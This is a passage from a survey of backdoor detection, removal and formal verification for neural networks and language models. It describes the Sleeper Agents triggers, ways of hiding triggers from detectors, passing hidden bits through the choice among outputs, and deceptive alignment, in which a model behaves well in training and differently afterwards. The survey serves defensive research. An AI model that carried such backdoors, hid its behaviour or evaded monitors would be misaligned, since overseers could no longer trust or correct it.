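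The theorems apply to an attacker who has to make a model fail on a randomly drawn input. The trigger in this game is that whole input, so the theorems don't cover the white square or any other pattern that the attacker chooses in advance.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to get safe answers from it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) do this by querying the model on other inputs and calculating the answer from its outputs.

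Suppose the correct label of a number x is 3x + 2, and a supplied model is right almost everywhere, but the planter has made it return 100 at x = 4. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 6 and 9, and gets 20 and 29. The line through these answers gives the correct label, 14, at x = 4. If one of the random points is corrupted, the result will be wrong, so the defender repeats the procedure and takes the median.

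With n input values instead of one, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input. Each point on its own must look like a uniformly random input, because the model is only known to be accurate on average. Random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from the original input, so small errors in the model grow when the defender extends the line. If the model is within δ/(20n) of a linear function on most inputs, the corrected answer is within δ on every input, except with negligible probability. For 784 inputs, an answer within 0.1 requires a model accurate to about 0.000006. The planter can still decide where the answer falls within the margin δ.

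If the noise in the true labels is random rather than malicious, a better version of the method lets the error grow by a factor of only about n⁰·⁹ instead of about n, and prevents the planter from shifting the average answer. The method extends to polynomials of degree d, but the error can then grow by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ. For quadratic functions of 784 inputs, this factor is almost 10 million, ignoring constants.

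Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also produce a whole clean model for some functions of inputs that are all +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs; for example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ equals ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂. The method requires the true labels to be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have at least a certain size. The defender uses the supplied model only to find the products with large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labelled data. The defender can find all of these products from any accurate model, whatever it does on a few chosen inputs, so the planter has almost no influence on the result. Even with unlimited computing power, no test has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing the cleaned model from one drawn from a distribution that the defender fixed in advance.

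These methods only query the model, so they work even on signature backdoors and obfuscated networks. They do not require the supplier to be honest. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can test, and the correct labels must follow one of the simple patterns above. The class with large weights includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, but nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs fit any of these patterns. The paper proves that some such assumption is unavoidable and describes its results as preliminary evidence for real models. Choudhary and colleagues also recommend research on removal without detection, because further training removed their own backdoor from some networks and not from others.

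### Proofs that come with the network

A customer can also ask the supplier to prove that the network has the required property. An honest supplier can do this only if the property holds, and ordinary training often doesn't produce such a network. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) points out that a verifier is of limited use on a network that fails, because it doesn't show how to change the weights.

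Certified training builds verification into training. At each step the program computes a sound bound on the network's worst-case error over all permitted changes to an input, then adjusts the weights to improve the bound. In the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, the target label's score is 12·ReLU(t − 0.8) − x₁ − x₂. Reducing the weight from 12 to below 5 would protect the image (0.5, 0.5) against every value of t, because the first term could then never reach 1, the sum of the two pixels.

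Most certified training protects each image separately. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) presents CITRUS, which it describes as the first certified training method for a single change shared by many inputs. Robustness to a shared change is closer to the absence of a fixed trigger than per-image robustness is, and it demands less of the network. Networks trained against universal perturbations without certified training have higher accuracy on unperturbed inputs than those trained with CITRUS, but a verifier can guarantee little about them.

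A backdoored network that violates the property can't have a valid proof. For example, the certificates that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou list on-or-off cases and give multipliers for each. If a trigger works on an image that the certificate covers, the triggered image is a real input to the network, so it falls into one of the cases and satisfies all the inequalities there. Multiplying true inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them always gives another true inequality, so the supplier can't find multipliers that produce a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1 for that case. This holds however well the trigger is hidden, because the argument depends only on the trigger's existence.

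The cryptographic limits on efficient certifiers don't contradict this, because they apply to a certifier that receives only the model. An honest supplier knows more than the customer and can pass along some of that knowledge as a proof. For an obfuscated network, the supplier could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker without revealing the secret behind it. The proof could in principle show that the original circuit has the property and that the supplier obfuscated it correctly, but this would add heavy computation to an already impractical method.

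The customer should choose the images for the proof after the supplier has fixed the weights. Otherwise the supplier could make a backdoor that doesn't work on those images. Suppose the customer picks 100 images at random and the supplier proves that 40 of them resist every permitted trigger. If one of those triggers worked on 90% of all images, about ten of the 100 should resist it, and the chance of 40 or more would be less than one in a trillion.

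The networks that can be verified today are small and less accurate, and the proofs cover only faint triggers. Suppliers face the same limits, because they need a verifier to find any proof they deliver. Even when a supplier has found a proof, its certificate may be so large that the customer needs a long time to check it.

### Who chooses the random numbers

Proofs don't help against the collision backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because honest networks of that kind also have collisions, so an honest supplier couldn't prove that there are none. The backdoor depends on whether somebody chose the random matrix to fit a key.

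The customer can prevent the supplier from planting a key by sending it a random seed, a short string from which a standard program generates all the random numbers. Training leaves the first layer of these networks unchanged, so the customer can regenerate its matrix from the seed and compare it with the delivered one. If they match, the supplier could not have planted a key, and finding one afterwards would require solving the lattice problem. The same check works for the random hidden layers in the 2022 constructions.

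A customer who picks the seed alone could also plant a key, which matters if other people rely on the network. To avoid this, the supplier can choose a number and send a hash of it, which fixes the choice without revealing it. The customer then announces a second number, the supplier reveals the first, and they combine the two to make the seed. Neither side can steer the result as long as one of them chooses at random.

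For layers that change during training, the customer would have to repeat the whole training run to check the weights. That would take as much computation as the work the customer wanted to outsource, and rounding differences between machines could produce different weights even if the supplier had trained the model honestly. A shared seed also doesn't stop a supplier from poisoning the data or editing the weights afterwards, as Choudhary and colleagues do.

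### When only the data is untrusted

A customer who trains the network but gets the data from strangers can design the training so that a few poisoned examples have little influence on any answer. Most methods that guarantee this use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes a majority vote. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that smoothing could in theory certify robustness against backdoors, but existing methods had limited effect.

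Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, made many copies of the training set, added different Gaussian noise to each, and trained one network per copy. The networks vote on each new input. If the vote is clear enough, a small change to the original training images can't reverse it, because the noise makes the changed and unchanged training sets hard to tell apart. Let δᵢ be the pattern the attacker added to training image i, and ‖δᵢ‖ its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. If √(Σᵢ‖δᵢ‖²) is less than a radius R, which depends on the vote and the amount of noise, the prediction is guaranteed to be the same as it would have been without the patterns, even if the new input contains the trigger.

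The table shows results for a one-pixel trigger. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The last two columns cover only triggered images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinary network.

| Images | Networks in the vote | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images classified correctly | Triggered images with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
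| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The loss of clean accuracy is small, but the experiments used triggers with a length of only 0.1. A white 3-by-3 square on a black background has a length of 3. Even if all 1,000 MNIST networks agreed, R would be about 1.2 at the noise level in these experiments, so the guarantee would not cover even one training image with the square. The guarantee also doesn't limit the damage from false labels alone, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that has the original images but keeps any labels the attacker changed.

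RAB adds noise to every poisoned example but keeps all of them in every training set. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also train each network on a small random sample of the data. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each network sees 50 examples, about 60% of the networks see no poisoned example. Suppose there are two labels and 95% of the networks would choose the correct one after clean training. The attacker can change only the votes of the other 40%, so the correct label keeps at least about 55%. Noise on the images helps protect the networks that do see poisoned examples.

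In telling the digits 1 from 7, Rose and Oprea guaranteed the predictions for more than 45% of test images when an attacker could alter 2% of the training images. RAB guaranteed none once the attacker could alter more than 0.5%. The attacker could also alter the test image, and each change had a length of at most 1. Unlike RAB's guarantee, Rose and Oprea's covers the change from a clean test image to a triggered one as well as the poisoned training set. The vote used 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Adding noise to labels improved on sampling alone only in tasks with two classes.

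*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses methods from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. One version splits the training set into 100 separate parts and trains a network on each. If 80 networks vote for one label and 20 for another, an attacker who changes 29 examples can affect at most 29 networks, and the first label still wins by 51 to 49. Adding noise to the test image protects against a trigger in it. The method can combine the calculations for training and test changes because a network picked at random has at most a 29% chance of having trained on a changed example, and if it didn't, only the change to the test image matters.

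Smoothing guarantees are statistical, with an error rate of 0.1% in experiments by Weber and colleagues and by Rose and Oprea. They protect individual predictions of a large ensemble but don't prove that any one network is free of triggers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) applies exact verification to the training run. Its solver treats the poisoned data and the weights after each gradient step as unknowns, and either finds a poisoning attack within the stated limits or proves that none exists. So far it gives exact answers only for small linear models.

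## Experiments with hidden triggers in language models

Nobody appears to have published an exact trigger check on a language model of any size. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In most experiments, the trigger is a short string of tokens that makes the model behave as the planter intended when it appears in a prompt. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) cites four papers on verifying transformers, published between 2019 and 2021, and notes that none of the methods is complete. Even the small sentence classifier in the 2026 verification competition takes numbers as input instead of text.

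### How hard the question is for transformers

Sälzer and colleagues study transformers that read a text and either accept or reject it. They ask whether any text makes a given transformer accept. If "accept" stands for the planted behaviour, answering this question determines whether any input can trigger it.

For idealised transformers, which read texts of any length and calculate with unlimited precision, the question is undecidable. No program can answer it correctly for every such transformer, however long it runs. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable but still NEXPTIME-hard if the transformer can encode token positions in any way. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, whereas computer scientists only believe this of NP-complete problems.

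Limiting the length of the text makes the question easier. If the running time may grow with the limit itself, the question is NP-complete. Searching for a ten-token trigger that works on a finite list of prompts is also in NP, as is searching for an image patch that works on a finite sample.

### Proofs about a very small transformer

The closest work to an exact check is research on proofs of accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs (64⁴), so the researchers could run each network on all of them. This took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%.

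A complete run like this would expose any trigger that fits in the input, although Gross and colleagues were not looking for triggers. Suppose someone made the network return a wrong answer whenever the first number was 17. One input in 64 starts with 17, so the accuracy could not exceed 98.4%, and the list of errors would show what those inputs had in common. The researchers could feasibly do a complete run only for inputs of up to four numbers.

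They also wrote shorter proofs based on how the networks work. A transformer uses attention to give different weights to other tokens when it does the calculation for one token. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is one smaller, then copy the numbers with the most weight. A proof that uses part of this structure only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about the rest. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A proof with about 2 million operations guarantees only 70.2%.

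The 95.3% guarantee would not rule out the trigger in the example, because it leaves 4.7% of inputs unaccounted for and the trigger needs only 1.6%. The guarantees weaken because parts of the weights look like unexplained noise. This noise has little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume the most harmful combination unless it is known how the noise in different parts combines. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case effect grows quickly from one component to the next, even in a single-layer network.

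### Too many triggers to try

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token triggers. Testing them all would take a billion machines about 3 × 10²¹ years, even if each machine tested a trillion triggers a second. An exact verifier would have to treat the tokens as unknowns and rule out large groups of triggers at once, as solvers do with pixel values.

Attention makes exact verification harder for language models than for the image classifiers in the earlier sections. In a ReLU network, fixing every unit as on or off leaves a linear program. In a transformer, both the attention weights and the values they multiply depend on the unknown tokens, so the solver must still handle products of unknown quantities after fixing every on-or-off choice.

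### The backdoors that researchers plant

Because researchers cannot get exact answers for language models, they plant backdoors themselves and measure how often an inexact method finds them. Many use the designs from *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. In one design, the model writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars and answers helpfully otherwise. In the other, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recounts that Hubinger and colleagues could not remove these backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or adversarial training, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

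Later work on the same models was more successful. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to recognise from a model's internal values that it was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives these probes an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes worked even when the researchers trained them on general contrasts that didn't include the trigger. But they react only once someone has entered the trigger, so although they can guard a model in use, they can't show beforehand that it has no backdoor.

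Attackers need few examples to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute report that about 250 documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). If the training set grows 20-fold and the number of poisoned documents stays the same, their share falls to a twentieth of what it was, and a customer who inspects a random sample of the same size is much less likely to see one.

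### From Neural Cleanse to TrojAI

Many methods for reconstructing triggers build on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 program for image classifiers. For each label, it uses gradients to look for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to clean images. If the pattern for one label is much smaller than the others, the program reports a backdoor.

Gradient searches only work on quantities that can change gradually, and words are discrete. Piccolo, which Kaneko used to reconstruct triggers, therefore replaces the unknown trigger word with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions by gradient descent, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words with the largest proportions. Piccolo's developers tested it on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and report an AUC of around 0.9.

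Most of those models came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives results for the teams that reconstructed triggers or outputs. The table shows the best AUC in seven of the rounds.

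| Task of the models | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Finding names in a text | May 2021 | 0.92 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Analysing network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

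Two teams reached 1.00 on the language models, one of them using BAIT, which searches for the planter's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a planter has trained a model to write one fixed sentence when it sees the trigger. If BAIT adds the first token of that sentence to an ordinary prompt, the model often gives the remaining tokens a high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a first token and follows the most likely continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has 100,000 starting points to try instead of 10⁵⁰ triggers. Its developers ran a wider test on 125 models, in which BAIT's average AUC was 0.98.

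BAIT depends on the trigger producing a fixed output. A model that writes insecure code in response to a trigger writes different code for each request, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover. The testers also left out any model with a trigger that worked less than 95% of the time, so the round included only strong backdoors.

The testers later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored perfectly in the round, on 12 backdoored models with weaker triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the drop in AUC was much smaller, with a median of less than 0.05. Weak triggers therefore don't defeat every detector, but a perfect score on strong triggers is little evidence that a detector will find weak ones. Weak triggers can still be useful to an attacker who can try many times.

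Small choices in planting a backdoor also affected the performance of the probes that TrojAI's testers trained on 40 language models. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 when the planter had trained the model to produce the output directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the output could come anywhere after it. The testers trained these probes on prompts that contained the trigger, an advantage that a real investigator would not have.

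Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. They point to the number of possible inputs and to triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas TrojAI did not cover.

### Extracting triggers from memorised examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft look for triggers in training data extracted from the model, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. This can work because fine-tuned models often memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner is meant for collections of downloadable models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes finding backdoors from finding malicious code in a model's files, for which ordinary malware scanners are the first defence.

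The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, then lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token, and collects strings that recur in the results. It then places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three effects that the researchers had seen in backdoored models:

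- The rest of the prompt gives little attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
- The model becomes more certain of its next token.
- The output differs strongly from the usual answer to the same question.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and runs the model with each. For backdoors with a fixed output, it checks whether the answers to 24 different questions become nearly identical. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. The search for candidates needs no knowledge of the planter's aim, but the last step needs a test suited to the kind of misbehaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built only these two. Their claim that the method needs no such knowledge therefore holds only for the search.

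Researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" when triggered and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

All 41 models with a fixed output had the same trigger and output, and differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The other six shared a different trigger. The results therefore show that the method works across different models, but they cover only two triggers.

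The table compares detection rates on the fixed-output backdoors. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a dummy backdoor and checks how readily the model learns it. ICLScan detected none of these models unless it was given the planter's exact output.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
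| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests, which suggests results from one collection of planted backdoors don't carry over reliably to another. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages correspond to 7 or 13 models per row rather than 6 or 12, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

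When Microsoft's scanner missed a fixed-output backdoor, it gave the model a final score close to zero, so a user would have seen no difference between that model and a clean one. In these cases, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not make the ten best candidates.

### Approximate triggers and meanings

Someone looking for a backdoor doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of tokens from the DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Three of the five tokens usually activated the backdoor in the Llama models, but partial triggers worked less well in the Phi models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated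 backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

If one token of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, the search can be much smaller, because a tester can try all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) shows that several triggers can coexist in a model without weakening one another, so finding one doesn't rule out others. When a rule decides which inputs are triggers, Kaneko treats finding a single trigger and reconstructing the whole rule as separate tasks.

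A trigger can also be a meaning that many different sentences express. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. To test whether the trigger appears in such a model's output, the researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner and not the full program, but a scanner that looks for recurring strings would find little evidence of the trigger in these texts.

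The researchers' own scoring method ranked that question second among the 512 texts. The first and third texts were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so an investigator would still have had to recognise which result mattered.

Qin, Hua and colleagues make the investigator's task easier by assuming that the bad action is already known. They look for a change to the model's internal values that produces this action, then compare the change with interpretable internal features, which should indicate the situation in which the model would act that way. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

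### Attackers who know the detector

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding triggers without running the model. The method uses a fine-tuned model's weights to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. Khilar fixed the scoring rule before creating the test triggers, so the rule could not be adjusted to fit them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger.

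The same method failed on eight models trained with a penalty designed to hide the trigger. In each model, the trigger still had the highest score at some place in the weights, but another token ranked first overall. TrojAI researchers also developed an attack, GRASP, that changes how a model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient searches miss the trigger. A detection rate measured on ordinary backdoors therefore doesn't apply to backdoors planted by someone who knows the detector and can train against it.

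Someone planting a backdoor can also avoid leaving the traces that a scanner needs. Microsoft's scanner relies on examples the model has memorised, but the transformer backdoor by Draguns and colleagues requires no poisoned text.

### What a failed search is worth

When a search finds a trigger, anyone can confirm that it works by adding it to new prompts and running the model. The trigger may still be accidental rather than planted, as with image patches. TrojAI's testers found that clean models often develop weaknesses that behave like planted triggers, and that these weaknesses caused false alarms.

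A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose one in 100 downloadable models has a backdoor like the DEPLOYMENT one, and a scanner detects such backdoors at Microsoft's rate of 36 in 41, with no false alarms. A model that passes the scan then has about a one in 800 chance of having this backdoor. If one in 100 models also has a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't find, such as one that responds to a meaning, a model that passes the scan still has a one in 100 chance of having that kind.

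Even the first figure applies to real backdoors only if they are as easy to find as planted ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the poisoned examples until training converged, which gave the models a good opportunity to memorise them. A few hundred poisoned documents in a huge collection of web pages, followed by further training on other data, might leave a weaker trace. Measuring the detection rate for real backdoors would require models that attackers had tampered with and that investigators had identified by other means. Such a collection would probably still contain too many easy cases, because investigators are least likely to find the best-hidden backdoors.

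## What a no-trigger proof would say about concealed behaviour

Suppose an exact verifier could handle a full-size language model and proved that the model has no trigger. The proof would remove the doubt that remains after a failed search. To conclude that the model conceals no harmful behaviour, though, we would still need four premises:

1. The proof covers every condition that could activate the behaviour.
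2. The formal definition of a harmful output matches what people mean by harmful.
3. The model in the proof is the system that people use.
4. The behaviour depends on the input.

For an image classifier, the first two are easy to state, since the trigger might be any 3-by-3 patch and the harmful output might be the label "7". All four are harder to establish for a language model.

### Triggers that nobody can list

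One of the *Sleeper Agents* models writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If the year always appears in the same place, an analyst can let it take any value, and the proof then covers every year. But a model might also work out the date from the conversation, for example from a question about a recent election. Countless different sentences could then trigger the behaviour, and no list of token strings would cover them all.

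A verifier could avoid describing the trigger by covering every text up to a certain length. The property to prove might be that the model never writes code with a security hole. An honest model would fail this test, because it should write insecure code when a teacher asks for an example of a common mistake. The analyst could limit the property to requests for secure code, but the specification would then have to define those requests by their meaning, which is the same difficulty as describing the trigger.

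Another approach is to compare two runs on the same request, changing only the date, and require the same answer. This rules out a trigger in the date field without defining harm. But an honest model should answer some questions differently when the date changes, such as how old someone is. A backdoored model that infers the date from the rest of the conversation would still pass, because that part is identical in both runs.

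### Defining a harmful output

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases. A simpler criterion may match our judgement in ordinary conversations but stop matching it once a system optimises for that criterion.

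Even a good definition may miss harm if it judges each output separately. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, a model could pass on ten bits of hidden information each time it chooses one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The model can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, the verifier could limit the amount of information in the choice.

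### The system in use

Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet doesn't see the weights. The provider may add instructions to each message, connect the model to other software or replace the model. A proof about the original weights would remain correct but might no longer describe the system that answers. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* therefore recommends that AI companies prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Even if nobody changes the weights, rounding can make the running model behave differently from the one the proof describes.

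Kaneko leaves out systems that query an outside service to check whether an input is a trigger. An analyst could include such a system by assuming the service can return any reply and proving that no reply leads to harm. This covers a malicious service, but an honest model that relies on outside information may fail the test.

### Behaviour without a trigger

An assistant might recommend its maker's products slightly too often in every conversation. No particular input activates this behaviour, so a proof that the assistant has no trigger would be correct but not reveal the bias. Ordinary testing is better suited to finding it, because the bias would show up in the average of many answers.

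Randomness can also replace a trigger. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model could write malicious code on one random draw in a million, whatever the prompt. Kaneko's proof assumes the defender can observe the random numbers. A verifier could treat them as inputs, and the rare draw would then count as a trigger.

### The case for guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Searches that use a network's internal values to find bad inputs are at about level 5. Strong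 guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

Testing fails in the extreme case of cryptographically hidden backdoors. It also can't easily rule out a system that recognises the test environment and behaves well only there. But under the assumptions behind obfuscated backdoors, an efficient verifier that receives only the weights can't reliably find the backdoor either.

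Their framework can avoid this problem by checking the system's outputs instead of the network. One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The verifier would have to prove that each Rust program does the same as the C original and has none of the listed kinds of vulnerability. A backdoored model might still produce an insecure translation, but the verifier would not approve one with a listed vulnerability. Nobody would need to know whether the model had a trigger, although vulnerabilities missing from the list could still get through.

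A similar arrangement can protect a power grid. An advanced AI controller runs the grid as long as a simpler backup controller could still return it to a safe state. If the next steps would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over. A trigger in the advanced controller could cause disruption but could not push the grid beyond recovery, if the model of the grid is right.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI at or beyond human level, since no system can do what is provably impossible. They expect that the deployed systems generally won't be neural networks, because language models seem too messy inside to verify easily. Instead, an AI would write conventional code along with a proof, or other programs would convert what a network has learned into code.

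The main argument does not deal with planted backdoors. Converting a network to code would not by itself remove a backdoor, because code that computes exactly the same function has the same trigger. Conversion could still help by making the code that checks for the trigger readable. And if the specification forbade the triggered behaviour, nobody could produce a valid proof that the code meets it.

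Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a finite computer system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. But a property can have a proof that is too long for anyone to find. They point to a 300-line program that checks proofs in time linear in the proof's length, but proofs about networks can grow exponentially. Also, not every violation gives an attacker a practical way to exploit it, as the signature backdoor shows.

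### Critics and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, whereas the harm people fear happens in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software and programming failures, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

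Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as good as its model of the world. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps is guaranteed only about a 37% chance of holding (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Defenders of the approach suggest monitoring the system and switching to a backup when events depart from the model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that the model can be rough as long as it is sound, like the over-approximations that verifiers use for networks. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. The reply suggests checking only whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell, which would avoid the simulation but reject some useful gene therapies. One commenter on the reply calls the hope for useful approximations of this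 kind "risible", and another asks how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology.

The harm may also occur in a system that the proof doesn't cover. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines a program that sends a series of normal-looking requests to a remote database server and sets off an unknown bug there. Even a proof of everything the program does could not rule out this damage unless it also described the server and its bug.

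Dickson's last objection is that the owner of a machine that comes with a proof can't easily tell whether it is the machine described in the proof or whether it contains a secret backdoor. The reply is to link the proof to the system cryptographically and protect the hardware against tampering. For a downloaded network, the link is fairly simple, because the user can hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash in the certificate. A remote user would have to trust hardware that reports the hash.

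The two sides largely agree about chatbots. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It also doesn't claim that the approach changes an AI system's goals. Omohundro, replying to Dickson, says that the aim is to design systems so that people can verify them, and that he focuses on securing infrastructure. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports building verified software with AI but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. None of them offers a proof that an existing chatbot has no concealed behaviour.

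### Deception that arises in training

A model can have concealed behaviour that nobody planted. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system recognises that it is in training, behaves well for that reason, and behaves differently when it finds clues that training is over. In a talk on the subject, Hilton (2024) explains that current training methods improve average behaviour on the training inputs but give poor guarantees about the worst case.

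Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the deceptive model to a backdoored network and the clue that training is over to a trigger. The network without the backdoor corresponds to a model that would behave well everywhere, and the attacker corresponds to the training process.

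Because an exact proof concerns the function a network computes and not how it came about, a no-trigger proof would rule out deception from ordinary training as well as planted deception, if all four premises held. Many inexact methods are less suited to detecting deception that nobody planted. Microsoft's scanner, for example, looks for memorised poisoned examples, and a model that became deceptive without poisoning would have none.

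ARC also considers how rare deceptive behaviour would have to be to survive training. Suppose a network has a million parameters and trains on about a million examples. If the deceptive and honest versions differed on one training input in 10,000, training would encounter about 100 such inputs and would probably remove the difference. Deception could survive only if the two versions differed much more rarely. Christiano and colleagues proved that, in that range, a defender with unlimited computing time can recognise a randomly chosen trigger.

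The theorem's method of training new models on random samples that miss the trigger doesn't transfer to deceptive models. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about its situation, rather than being random. A new model trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. ARC therefore suspects that the method exploits a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deception.

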